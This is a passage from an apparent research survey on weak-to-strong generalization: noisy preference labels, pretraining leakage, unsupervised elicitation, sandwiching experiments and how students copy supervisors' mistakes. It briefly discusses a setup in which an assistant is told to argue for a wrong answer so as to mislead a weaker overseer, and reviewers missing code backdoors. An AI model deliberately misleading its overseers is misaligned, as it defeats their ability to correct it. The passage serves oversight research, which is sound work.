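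The rate of labelling errors varies greatly between datasets. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates it at 39% for HH-RLHF, a widely used collection of human choices about helpfulness and harmlessness, and at 1.4% for PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset that people and language models labelled together. Any such estimate depends on a standard for which labels are wrong, and some of the 39% may be honest differences in taste. The contrast still fits the evidence that clear-cut safety questions are easier to label than general helpfulness.

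Human choices are the weak labels in the real oversight problem, but preference experiments such as those in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) use them as the ground truth and to train the strong ceiling. If the labellers preferred a program with a hidden security hole and the student chose the safer one, the test would count the student's choice as a mistake. A PGR of 1 means that the student predicts the labellers' choices as well as the strong ceiling does. If the labellers can't judge the answers reliably, this is the imitation that the experiment is supposed to detect.

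### Can weak labels be better than human ones?

If human choices are imperfect, a model that learns from weak labels might end up better than one that learns from people. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) tested this in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*. They trained a small model on 30% of a human preference dataset and had it label the other 70%. They then trained a much larger model on that second part, using either the original human labels or the small model's labels. In a third version, they weighted each weak label by the small model's confidence. The weight is 2(*p* − 0.5), where *p* is the probability the small model assigns to its chosen response being the better one, so a label with *p* = 0.5 gets no weight and one with *p* = 0.75 gets half the full weight.

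The researchers used two pairs of models and three training algorithms, for six comparisons, each averaged over three datasets. Plain weak labels beat human labels in only two of the six. All six differences were about one percentage point or less, and the researchers ran each experiment once, so this is best read as a tie. The confidence-weighted labels beat human labels in all six comparisons, by 1.9 to 6.4 points. The weighting does not explain the whole gain, because the small models in the plain version had also learned to label differently. On HH-RLHF and its two subsets, labellers trained that way matched the human choice on 52–57% of pairs, compared with 63–69% for those in the weighted version.

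The weak labels contradict people on about a third of pairs, yet they appeared to make better training data than people's own labels. This may be because the small model learns what human choices have in common and misses the individual slips, while the weighting reduces the influence of pairs that are too close to call. Alternatively, the scoring may favour the weak labels. A separate reward model, rather than a person, judged how often each trained model's answer improved on the one it gave before preference training. If the reward model and the small labeller share a bias, such as one towards longer answers, the weak labels will look better than they are. The large models may also have had different starting points, because Afzali and colleagues first trained each one on the responses favoured by its own set of labels, and a model that starts out worse has more room to improve.

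Whichever explanation is right, other models scored higher than the one trained on human labels, so it was not a ceiling in this experiment. If the researchers had treated it as one, PGR could have exceeded 1, but that would have meant only that human choices were not the best training data available. For contested judgements, a so-called ceiling is a point of comparison that shows how well the strong model does with the labels the researchers trust most. To bring it closer to an upper limit, they would need better judgements than the supervisor can give, for instance from experts who had more time, could check the facts and had to explain their choices.

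### Choosing a suitable task

A task for a weak-to-strong experiment needs trustworthy answers from a source other than the supervisor's judgement. Running a program can expose a bug that a reader would miss, and a proof checker can confirm an argument that few people could follow. For questions about values, researchers have to decide whose considered judgement counts and collect it under better conditions than the supervisor has. If thoughtful people still split evenly, marking either answer wrong would be arbitrary, so the example may belong in a study of disagreement.

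The supervisor should do better than chance but still be wrong often, including on cases that matter. On a balanced yes/no task, labels that are right half the time give the student almost no information about the intended task. If the supervisor is nearly always right, the student has little room to improve on it. The GPT-2 supervisor in the safety pilot was in a useful range, with 72.5% accuracy. That average does not show whether it failed on subtle dangers or on harmless requests that contain an alarming word. Only failures on subtle dangers resemble the problem of overseeing a more capable system.

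Finally, the strong model must score well above its supervisor after training on trusted answers, and that score should reflect something the model can judge. These requirements rule out Enron-style privacy tasks, where the larger model did worse, and ethical questions that a small model can already answer.

Code security could meet all of these conditions. Researchers could insert vulnerabilities into working programs and record where they are. They could then use a supervisor that spots obvious flaws but misses those spread across several files, and a student that can find both kinds when trained on the record. The answers would be reliable, and people need advanced models to make this kind of judgement. The main weakness is that the test would only cover flaws that somebody thought of. A student might also learn to detect signs of tampering instead of vulnerabilities, so the researchers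 would need to make equally conspicuous but harmless edits to the safe programs.

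## Does the strong model already know the task from its training data?

In a code-security experiment, the student might find a planted flaw by working out what the program does, or it might recognize the flaw because it read many reports of similar bugs in pretraining. Burns and colleagues list this pretraining leakage among the main disanalogies between their experiments and the real problem of overseeing stronger AI.

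School science is the clearest case. The web is full of simple science questions followed by their answers, and Burns and colleagues think it highly likely that their models' training data contained questions like the ones they tested. A student trained on such pages has already learned most of what it needs, so a modest number of labels from its supervisor, many of them wrong, can be enough to indicate that the task is to pick out correct answers.

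Nobody has written down correct verdicts on programs that no person can follow, so a future model that can judge such programs will have learned to do so as a by-product of other training. Burns and colleagues call such abilities latent and expect them to be harder to elicit, though they offer this as an intuition. If they are right, a high PGR on science questions is little evidence of how well weak labels would work on these programs.

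### Signs of leakage in the 2023 results

The original experiments provide indirect evidence. On seven of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues compared fine-tuning with prompting, using an instruction with or without five solved examples. Prompting worked poorly for most model sizes. But for the largest models, prompting with five correctly solved examples did about as well on many tasks as fine-tuning on correct labels. Five examples are too few to teach a model science, so these models must have had the ability already.

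The labels still mattered, because prompts with five weakly labeled examples gave worse results than prompts with five correctly labeled ones. But for the largest students, prompting with five weak labels matched or beat plain fine-tuning on weak labels, though fine-tuning with the confidence method was usually better than both. Burns and colleagues are wary of prompting and suspect that leakage helps it more than fine-tuning, but they did not test this.

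The models' training data included chess games, but only by players with an Elo rating of 1800 or higher, roughly the level of a strong club player. These players did not always make the best move, so the data did not simply contain the puzzle answers. Still, a model that continues a game as they would has a fair chance of finding the right move, even without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on labels from a very weak supervisor can make the model play less like them, which would explain why some chess students did worse than the same model with no fine-tuning.

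The extra training on ChatGPT conversations may have caused a similar leak. Burns and colleagues suggest preventing this by collecting the replies only from weaker models.

### A test with no human answers in the training data

Burns and colleagues ran one experiment designed to avoid leakage, using images. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The students were built on DINO models, which are pretrained on images without category labels. AlexNet labelled 40,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection sorted into categories. The researchers kept each DINO network fixed, trained a linear classifier (a weighted sum of the network's features) on AlexNet's labels, and tested it on 10,000 other photographs.

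| Student | Weak supervisor | Student trained on weak labels | Strong ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller DINO model (ResNet-50) | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| Larger DINO model (ViT-B/8) | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

For the larger model, the PGR is (64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6) = 7.6 / 18.3 ≈ 0.42. The student improved on its supervisor even though its pretraining included no examples of people naming what was in a picture. Weak-to-strong generalization therefore does not depend on leakage, at least for image categories.

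That qualification matters a good deal, for three reasons. First, photographs of the same kind of object tend to look alike, so a network that learns to describe images will probably separate many of the categories without help. It is much less clear that a language model would separate safe programs from unsafe ones as neatly. Second, the students had only a linear layer to adjust, which limited how closely they could copy AlexNet's mistakes, whereas fine-tuning usually changes a whole language model. Third, a language model, unlike DINO, has read what people believe, and it may represent human misconceptions as easily as the truth.

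### Matching correct labels with no labels

If a model already has an ability, it may not need a supervisor to bring it out. Methods of unsupervised elicitation draw out a model's own answers with no outside labels. In June 2025 Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced one called internal coherence maximization (ICM). It searches for the set of labels that makes the most sense as a whole to the model, using this score:

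score = α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions)

To measure mutual predictability, the researchers hide one label, show the model all the other labelled examples, and record the probability it gives to the hidden label. They repeat this for every example and add up the logarithms of the probabilities. The second term penalizes contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum that are both marked true. Without it, the search could mark every statement true, which would make the labels perfectly predictable but useless. The constant α sets the balance between the two terms.

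The search runs as follows:

1. Give a few examples, typically eight, random labels.
2. Pick another example and give it the label the model finds most likely in light of the others.
3. Repair any contradictions this creates, changing older labels if necessary.
4. Keep the new labels if the score rises by Δ > 0. If it falls, keep them with probability e^(Δ/*T*), where *T* shrinks over time so that the search becomes stricter.
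5. Return to step 2, sometimes picking an example that already has a label, so that early mistakes can be corrected.

Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama base models, which are openly available, on the resulting labels.

| Task | Accuracy with reference labels | Accuracy with ICM labels |
|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school maths problem correct? (GSM8K) | 78.1% (correct labels) | 77.0% |
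| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% (correct labels) | 90.9% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 65.5% (one person's choice per pair) | 68.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5% (correct labels) | 79.7% |

The blog task is the most interesting case for leakage. Five recruited annotators got only 60% of the test pairs right, so the model is much better at this task than people. It is also hard to think of web pages where anyone demonstrates the skill. A model could acquire it as a latent ability, because guessing who is writing helps predict the next word. If so, latent abilities in language models are sometimes easy to elicit, contrary to the intuition of Burns and colleagues. However, the corpus dates from 2006, and the model may have been trained on some of the posts along with details about their authors.

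Wen and colleagues also built a task that ICM was bound to fail. They defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, but told the model only to pick the better poem. ICM did no better than guessing. The model would have needed a supervisor's labels to learn this preference, because it could not have inferred it from the task description. On GSM8K, by contrast, the model already has roughly the same concept of "correct" as the researchers.

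### How little it takes

These tasks don't require a method as elaborate as ICM. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, January 2026) put a few examples with random labels into the prompt. This recovered 53–93% of the gap between the untrained model and the same model prompted with many correct labels. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label came within one percentage point of prompts with correct labels. Randomly labeled examples show the model what the questions look like and what form an answer should take, but they give it no information about which answers are right.

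A second method feeds the model's own predictions back into the next prompt and removes contradictions between rounds. Models fine-tuned on these labels recovered 91–99% of the performance gap between the untrained model and one fine-tuned on correct labels.

Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM. With the published code, the accuracy of its labels on Alpaca rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. They also found that the TruthfulQA experiment leaked information about the correct labels, because its rule for contradictions used them to decide which answers had to agree. One obviously false answer could therefore settle several doubtful ones, which makes the 90.9% figure weak evidence. The broader finding still holds, because much simpler methods come close to correct labels on the other tasks.

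This holds only for small training sets, though. All these comparisons used about 2,000 examples. With about 30,000, fine-tuning on correct labels gained roughly ten more percentage points, while the label-free methods gained less, stayed level or collapsed. Shrivastava and colleagues infer that a large training run teaches the model something new. If the strong ceiling comes from fine-tuning on tens of thousands of correct labels, part of the gap below it may therefore reflect knowledge the model lacked before that training, which no elicitation method could recover.

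### Adding a label-free baseline

If a student reaches the same score with a weak supervisor's labels, correct labels or no labels, the experiment shows that the model can do the task but shows almost nothing about learning from flawed supervision. Researchers can't detect this from PGR alone.

The remedy is to measure a fourth score, that of the strong model with no informative labels. The PGR then splits into two parts:

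PGR = (label-free − weak) / (ceiling − weak) + (student − label-free) / (ceiling − weak)

In the invented example used earlier to illustrate PGR, the supervisor scored 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, giving a PGR of 0.5. If a label-free method scores 72%, 0.4 of that PGR was achievable without a supervisor, and the weak labels added 0.1. If the label-free method scores 78%, the weak labels lowered PGR by 0.1. If it scores 90%, supervision has no room to help, and the task is a poor choice for the experiment. This split shows what the student could have achieved without the labels, but not how it arrived at its answers.

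A model's score before it is trained on the task is the easiest baseline to collect, but it can be misleadingly low because it doesn't show what training could bring out. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested two versions of the open model OLMo, saved at different points in its pretraining. Each solved 3.5% of a set of synthetic arithmetic problems. After the same training with rewards for correct answers, the best runs reached 8.5% for one version and 55% for the other.

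Researchers should report at least three label-free scores: the untrained model with a good prompt, the same model with randomly labelled examples in the prompt, and a label-free training method that sees as many examples as the student does. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) uses the first two as standard baselines and finds that unsupervised methods do markedly worse on more realistic data. It would take little extra work to also fine-tune the student on the supervisor's labels after shuffling them among the examples, which keeps the format and the proportion of each answer but removes the information about individual examples.

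Small details can distort these baselines. The prompts in the ICM experiments ended with a stray space, which makes Llama models more likely to continue with a number than with a word. When Shrivastava and colleagues removed the space, the untrained model improved slightly and the randomly labelled prompts improved more. On the blog task, they measured about 75% for the untrained model, compared with Wen and colleagues' 65% or so, and they suspect that prompt format explains part of the difference. Correct labels give about 78%, so only about three points are left to recover. Researchers must also choose the prompt and the stopping point without consulting the ground truth, or the baseline is no longer label-free.

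### What pretraining has to supply

Two theoretical papers from May 2026 try to explain why weak labels work at all. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) represents the concept to be learned as a direction in *d*-dimensional space. A random direction overlaps with the correct one by only about 1/√*d*, which is close to zero when *d* is large. If the concept is hard enough, a model that starts from a random direction fails to learn it even from correct labels.

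Pretraining helps by providing a better starting direction. Once the overlap passes a threshold, training on weak labels pulls the model towards the true concept, because the truth in the labels outweighs their bias. The expected squared distance from the truth then falls towards a limit of at most

7δ*G*/μ + 2φ²/μ²

In this expression, φ bounds how far the weak labels push the student away from the true concept on average, and μ measures how strongly the true concept pulls it back. The first term is noise from learning one example at a time, where δ is the size of the learning steps and *G* is the noise in each. A more biased supervisor leaves the student further from the true concept, however long the student trains.

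Yao and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 154 saved versions of the language model Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, using models of about one billion parameters as supervisors. The tasks were human preferences about helpfulness and AI-assisted judgements of harmlessness. Students built on the first 15 or so versions of Pythia essentially failed to beat their supervisor. Students built on later versions beat it, and their scores then levelled off. These results correlated more strongly with how well a linear classifier could detect the concept from a version's features (R² of about 0.90 for Pythia on harmlessness) than with how well that version predicted text in general. Part of that correlation follows from the setup, because the students were also linear classifiers on the same features.

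Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give pretraining a smaller role. In their model, pretraining has narrowed the concept down to a region of *s* dimensions but has not found the concept's direction within it. The weak labels then identify the direction, and the number of examples required grows roughly as *s*^(3/2), regardless of how large the full space is. This fits the idea that a few poor labels can be enough to point at something already present in the model. However, the paper does not guarantee that the student finds the direction more accurately than its supervisor, so the result explains learning from few labels better than it explains why a student would surpass its supervisor. The result also assumes a small, idealized network and a student that generates nearly all its practice examples from the relevant region.

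In 2023, Burns and colleagues trained linear classifiers on a strong model's features, using correct labels, and got an average accuracy of 72% across several language tasks. When they fine-tuned the model on weak labels first, the classifiers reached 78%, compared with 82% for fine-tuning the full model on correct labels. Fine-tuning on weak labels had apparently made the right concept easier for a linear classifier to extract, even where the model's own answers did not fully reflect it.

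Under both theories, a concept would provide a good starting direction whether the model learned it by reading people's correct answers or formed it in some other way. To find out whether the concept's origin matters, researchers have to control what the model has read.

### Keeping the task out of the training text

The simplest control is to use questions written after the training data was collected. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialized in mathematics, the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a popular test. The model completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. Qwen completed 20% of the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and none of the 30 from 2025.

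This check doesn't require access to the training data and should be routine for weak-to-strong tasks, but it detects only memorized wording. New competition problems still resemble old ones, and they soon become training data for the next model. They are also too few for the usual experiment, which needs thousands of examples. Anthropic's 2026 tests, which models could not solve from memory, come closest to a weak-to-strong version of this control.

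For synthetic tasks, a program can generate any number of new questions with exact answers. A dispute about reinforcement learning shows why this is useful. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that when researchers rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random, its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Wu and colleagues attribute the gain from random rewards to memorized problems. On newly generated arithmetic problems, they found that only correct rewards improved performance steadily, while random rewards made training unstable. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes other conflicting results, including experiments in which random rewards made reasoning worse.

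Mao and colleagues show that memorized answers can't be the whole explanation. They trained an OLMo model with random rewards on questions made of random text fragments, keeping only the instruction to solve a maths problem. The model had already begun a late stage of pretraining on selected, task-focused text. Its accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, no measurement exceeded 23%. The questions and rewards contained no mathematics to learn, so the model must already have had the skill. The best runs overstate how well the method works, since average gains in a related experiment were at most 13.7 points. This agrees with Wu and colleagues' finding that random rewards are unreliable. Even so, a synthetic task can remove every memorized answer and still test a skill that the model has practised on many similar problems.

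Removing the skill means changing the training text, which would be convenient to try with chess because recorded games come with the players' ratings. Researchers could pretrain one model on games by strong players and another only on games by players about as good as the weak supervisor, then give both the same weak labels. If the second student recovered much less of its own gap, leakage would have inflated the earlier results. Using the saved versions of Pythia and OLMo would avoid pretraining new models, but it would be a worse test because an early version has read less of everything, not just less of the relevant text. Filtering may also lower the model's ceiling and leave little to elicit, since a model that has never read strong play may not be able to play well.

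Reinforcement learning could restore that ability without putting examples of it in the training text. The chess model trained on weak games could play against itself until it was far better than any player in its training data, and a chess engine could still supply the correct answers for scoring. Burns and colleagues did not test this method, though it seems closest to how developers now train models for mathematics and code, where a program can check the result.

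But the ability would have to be new, and the random-reward experiments show that improvement during reinforcement learning does not prove that it is. To check, researchers should train a second copy of the model with random rewards for the same length of time. Only what the first copy can do and the second can't might have come from the real rewards. The weak supervisor should then label tasks that depend on that difference, such as puzzles that only the first copy can solve after both are trained on the correct answers.

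## Who should play the weak supervisor, and how much do its mistakes matter?

The student learns from the supervisor's labels as well as from what it has read, so an experiment needs to control both. The supervisor is usually a small language model standing in for people, who would make mistakes for different reasons. A human reviewer may lack the knowledge to judge a program, run out of time to read it, or see only part of it.

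The cause of a supervisor's mistakes matters because it determines which examples get wrong labels. Even if two supervisors are each right 70% of the time, the student of one may do no better than its supervisor while the student of the other gets nearly everything right.

### Three kinds of weakness

| Supervisor | Weakness it imitates | Cost | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A smaller model | Too little ability | Computing time | Its mistakes may be unlike people's |
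| A non-expert person | Missing knowledge or skill | Recruiting, screening and paying people, plus experts or an answer key | The "non-expert" may turn out to be good at the task |
| A capable judge denied time or information | Work too long to read, or partly hidden | Pay, though the same judge can supply correct answers later | The judge could understand the work, and may know when they are guessing |

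A small model gives wrong answers because the task is too hard for it, which is the weakness that matters most for overseeing stronger AI. Researchers can also have it label as many examples as they like, and adjust its accuracy by changing its size. But it may not fail on the same examples as a person would.

Non-expert supervisors make real human mistakes, but researchers must find a task that ordinary people fail and someone else can score. They can avoid part of that difficulty by limiting a capable judge's time or information instead. For example, a person who first judges a long document in five minutes can later read all of it and provide the ground truth.

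### Sandwiching

In 2021, Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed testing oversight on a model that is better at a task than one group of people and worse than another. The method became known as sandwiching because the model's ability lies between those of the two groups. Cotra's example was medical advice from GPT-3, a language model trained on more medical research than any doctor has read, along with a great deal of outdated and mistaken writing. People with no medical training would try to get it to give only sound advice, without consulting a doctor or a textbook, and doctors would judge the result at the end.

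Sandwiching gives the weak supervisors more freedom than a weak-to-strong experiment does. They can question the model, compare its answers and train it in any way they like, whereas the usual weak supervisor labels each example in isolation. In both designs, a weaker party supervises and a better-informed one evaluates the results.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Participants could chat with a 52-billion-parameter assistant but not train it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. One task tested people who lacked knowledge, using multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, many of which require specialist knowledge. The other tested people who lacked time. It used QuALITY, which asks about short stories of around 5,000 words that take 15 to 30 minutes to read, and participants had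 five minutes.

Each task had five participants, who answered 100 questions with the assistant and a different 100 without it.

| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Four people voting, without the model | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people voting, each with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
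| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The table covers four people per task because Bowman and colleagues excluded one participant from each group. Without help, one scored 84% on the exam questions, apparently because they were unusually good at trivia, and the other scored 89% on the timed reading, apparently because they were unusually good at speed-reading. Both scores were well above those of the other participants and the model. Including these two would have broken the requirement that supervisors be weaker than the model, but excluding them made it harder to see cases where the assistant was no help. Anyone who recruits human supervisors will face this choice, and should measure the supervisors' ability on separate questions before the experiment begins.

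Participants underrated themselves more in the timed reading than on the exam questions. Without the model, they were 38% confident on average and right 49% of the time in the timed reading, compared with 54% and 57% on the exam questions. People know when they haven't finished a story, but a reviewer who reads a whole program and misses the backdoor has no such warning. Time pressure may therefore produce mistakes that are too easy to filter out, since researchers can discard the answers the supervisor was unsure of.

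This changed when participants had help from the model. On the exam questions, their confidence rose to 80% but their accuracy rose to only 75%. Even when the combined answer of the four assisted participants had the highest level of confidence, it was wrong 19% of the time. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept plausible but false claims because they knew too little to check them. A small model that labels examples without help never makes this kind of mistake.

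Bowman also suggested in 2022 that a deliberately weakened language model could play the non-expert, an arrangement called artificial sandwiching. For example, the weakened model might see only a short stretch of a text while its assistant sees all of it. Researchers could then try out an idea in hours instead of weeks. But if the two models differ only in ability, the weaker one should simply ask the stronger one for the answer and believe it, so the experiment wouldn't test oversight. Researchers may therefore have to give the assistant a reason to mislead, for instance by telling it to argue for a wrong answer.

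Hiding information from the supervisor could also produce weak labels. The supervisor could read only a written summary of a program before judging whether it is safe, while the student reads the code. The supervisor would then mislabel programs whose summaries leave out the danger. This setup reasonably imitates a manager who relies on reports, but not an engineer who reads every line and still doesn't understand what the program does.

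### What two minutes of pressure does to people

Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) used both small models and hurried people as supervisors in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, so they could check whether a finding from one also held for the other. Burns and colleagues had something similar in mind when they proposed using third-grade children.

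Online workers wrote answers to 1,000 everyday instructions, spending one to two minutes on each, and the researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on the results. Workers then picked the better of two answers, taking 30 seconds to a minute per pair. The researchers compared two ways of using these choices. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method, continues training the model so that it favours the chosen answers. Iterative label refinement instead uses the choices to repair the training data. When a worker prefers a model's answer to the one a person wrote, the model's answer can replace it, and the researchers later retrain the model from scratch.

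Refinement beat DPO on school mathematics, database queries and instruction following when small models were the supervisors. It also beat DPO when hurried people were the supervisors, though this was tested only on instruction following. This agreement is encouraging for anyone who relies on small models, but it covers only one ranking on one task, and another language model, GPT-4o, judged the answers.

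The human results also most resembled the simulations with poor written answers but reliable choices between answers. Workers had only a minute, which was too short to write a good answer but long enough to recognize one. One worker, asked to explain "random forest", a machine learning method, described a forest missing from maps. When the model offered a correct explanation, the worker comparing the two chose it. Supervisors would not have this advantage if both answers were too difficult for them to judge. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that time pressure may not reproduce errors caused by limited ability, and suggest competition mathematics or programming as a closer test.

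### Equal accuracy, different results

An average error rate doesn't show which labels are wrong. Burns and colleagues explored this in an appendix, beginning with SciQ, a set of school-level science questions. They ran each question through a medium-sized model and recorded its features, the numbers that represent the question inside the network. Each supervisor was a linear classifier that used only the first *k* features. The student was also a linear classifier but used all the features, so it could reproduce any supervisor exactly by giving the remaining features zero weight.

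The supervisors learned from 10,000 examples with correct labels and then labelled another 13,000 for the student. The student gained little, and it agreed with its supervisor much more often than the supervisor was right, so it had learned many of its supervisor's mistakes.

Burns and colleagues then replaced the supervisors' labels with correct ones and flipped enough of them at random to bring the accuracy back to the same level. This time, the student became far more accurate than its labels. Suppose that each label is wrong with probability ε, whatever the question. Then

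P(label is "yes") = 1 − ε if the true answer is yes, and ε if it is no.

As long as ε is below one half, the true answer is always the more likely label. With ε = 0.3, a student that learns the label probabilities perfectly and always gives the more likely answer scores 100%, although 30% of its labels were wrong. If the supervisor is instead wrong about every chemistry question and right about everything else, and chemistry makes up 30% of the questions, the same student learns to give the wrong answer to every chemistry question and scores 70%.

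Real supervisors make both kinds of mistake. In a third version, Burns and colleagues added random errors to the labels from the supervisor that used 300 features. The student recovered to roughly the accuracy of the original labels, removing the added errors but keeping the supervisor's own mistakes.

This can inflate PGR. Suppose a supervisor's considered judgement is right 75% of the time, but slips reduce the accuracy of its labels to 65%. A student that doesn't repeat the slips scores 75%. If the ceiling is 85%, its PGR is (75 − 65) / (85 − 65) = 0.5, even though it has learned nothing the supervisor didn't already know. To detect this, researchers can ask the supervisor to label some examples several times and compare the student's accuracy on them with that of the supervisor's most common answers.

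Burns and colleagues then used full fine-tuning on several language datasets. They started with correct labels and flipped as many as a real weak model got wrong, using various rules to choose which ones to flip.

| Labels they made wrong | A supervisor this resembles |
|---|---|
| Random examples | One who makes careless slips |
| The longest questions | One who loses track of long material |
| The shortest questions | One who misreads questions that give little context |
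| Those on which the strong ceiling was least confident | One who fails where the task is hard |
| Those on which the strong ceiling was most confidently right | One with a misconception that the strong model does not share |

The results varied widely although the error rate was the same. When the longest questions had the wrong labels, the student picked up the pattern quickly, since "reverse the answer if the question is long" is an easy rule to learn. With random errors, it often kept improving throughout training. With labels from a real weak model, the results fell in between, and the student often improved for a while before it began to learn the mistakes. A team could get almost any PGR by choosing which labels to corrupt. Random errors make the results look particularly good, and Burns and colleagues warn that they are very unlike the errors people would make.

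In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues made the supervisor trivially easy to imitate by adding a sentence to every question that gave the supervisor's verdict and asked what the student thought. The average PGR fell to 0.002, compared with about 0.2 on the same tasks without the sentence. With the confidence method, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046.

This test is a worst case, because no real student would see its supervisor's verdict beside every question. It is still partly realistic, since people often tell an assistant what they believe when they ask it to check something. The test also shows that the strong model's knowledge did little to stop it from copying the supervisor. It could still have answered the science questions, but copying the verdict fitted the labels better.

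### Which mistakes can a student inherit?

The linear experiment has a counterpart in theory. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, divide a supervisor's error into a part that the student is able to represent and a part that it is not. In the simplest version of their model, with errors measured as average squares,

supervisor's error = inherited part + filtered part

student's error = inherited part + floor

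The floor is the error the student would make even with correct labels, so the student beats its supervisor only when the filtered part of the supervisor's error is larger than the floor. In one example, the supervisors have an average error of 5 in each of two situations. The student's error is 3 in the first and 6 in the second, which is worse than the supervisors' average. The student does worse in the second because the supervisors' largest errors there are of a kind it can represent.

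Li and Cai also show that researchers may not be able to tell from the supervisors' labels which situation they are in. They construct two cases with the same questions, supervisor labels and trained students, but different correct answers. The first supervisor's student is worse than its supervisor in one case and better in the other. More unlabelled data cannot distinguish the two cases, but a modest number of trusted labels can. The proofs cover linear students, not the fine-tuning of a whole language model, so they are better at explaining the SciQ experiment than at predicting what a large student will do.

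*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025), which tested students on mathematics, warns that simple filtering of suspicious labels can lower the quality of the remaining questions and leave the student weak on hard ones. If a supervisor's mistakes are concentrated on hard questions, filtering them out also removes the hard questions.

### Measuring imitation

Student-supervisor agreement, the share of test questions on which the two give the same answer, is most useful when researchers calculate it separately for the questions that the supervisor got right and wrong. For a yes/no task, let *a* be the supervisor's accuracy, *c* the share of its correct answers that the student repeats, and *e* the share of its mistakes that the student repeats. Then

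student accuracy = *ac* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *e*)

agreement = *ac* + (1 − *a*)*e*

Subtracting the first line from the second gives

agreement − student accuracy = (1 − *a*)(2*e* − 1).

Agreement is therefore higher than the student's accuracy exactly when the student repeats more than half of the supervisor's mistakes. In the earlier invented example, the supervisor's accuracy is 60% and the student's is 75%. If they agree on 79% of the questions, *e* is 0.55. If they agree on 67%, it is 0.4. The PGR is 0.5 in both cases, but the first student repeats more of its supervisor's errors and makes fewer new ones.

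A student can repeat its supervisor's mistake without having copied it. A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so two models will often make the same mistake independently on a question that is hard for both. The strong ceiling is a useful comparison because it was not trained on the weak labels. If the ceiling repeats 20% of the supervisor's mistakes and the student repeats 55%, training on the weak labels probably accounts for most of the difference.

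Burns and colleagues found that students given plain training agreed with their supervisors at a consistently high rate, often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. This held for language questions, chess and human preferences. Surprisingly, larger students agreed less with their supervisors, even though they had more capacity to learn the supervisors' mistakes and their training rewarded them for doing so. On language questions, the drop was especially steep where the supervisor was wrong.

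Some of this trend might arise because larger models have learned more and so share fewer mistakes with any supervisor. Burns and colleagues suggest that large pretrained models may also have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller ones, at least with limited fine-tuning data. For example, a small network might get a science question wrong because of a quirk in its few million weights, and a larger network has no existing representation of that quirk.

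### Why human mistakes may be easier to copy

In EleutherAI's framing, the student starts fine-tuning with a bias toward some rules over others. The labels fit the supervisor's rule better than they fit the truth, but the student may still learn the truth if its initial bias toward it is strong enough.

A simplified calculation shows how large that lead has to be. Suppose the student is choosing between two rules, "answer correctly" and "answer as the supervisor would", and allows for a 20% chance that any label is a slip. Labels on which the rules agree do not help it choose. When they disagree, the label matches the supervisor's rule, which the student expects with probability 0.8 under that rule and 0.2 under the other. After *m* such examples,

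odds of truth against imitation = starting odds × (0.2 / 0.8)^*m*.

Each disputed label divides the odds by four, so ten of them cancel a starting lead of a million to one. A supervisor that is wrong 30% of the time produces ten disputed labels in about 33 examples, and experiments use thousands of examples. Fine-tuning does not follow this calculation exactly, but it suggests that a student avoids imitating the supervisor only if the supervisor's rule starts out extremely implausible. A large network could easily assign that little initial probability to a small network's quirks. But "what a person would say" is a much more plausible rule for a model pretrained to predict what people wrote.

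Burns and colleagues' worry about imitation saliency depends on this difference. If stronger models are also better at predicting human mistakes, the effect of size could reverse, and larger students would copy those mistakes more faithfully than smaller ones.

That last step is a conjecture. The SciQ and printed-verdict experiments show that imitation takes over when it is easy, but not that human mistakes are easy for a language model to imitate. Chess provides some indirect evidence. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested their chess programs using the Maia bots, networks that other researchers had trained to play like people at particular skill levels. If a network can learn to play like a mediocre player, at least some of that player's mistakes must be predictable. Zhang and colleagues also trained their own network to predict the moves in people's games, and found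 signs that its internal representations encoded who was playing as well as who was winning.

### When people's mistakes cancel out

Zhang and colleagues' main experiment had a more hopeful result. They trained small networks from scratch on chess games from Lichess, using only games by players below a certain rating. The network trained on players rated up to 1000 and the one trained on players rated up to 1300 both reached about 1500, which made them better than anyone they learned from.

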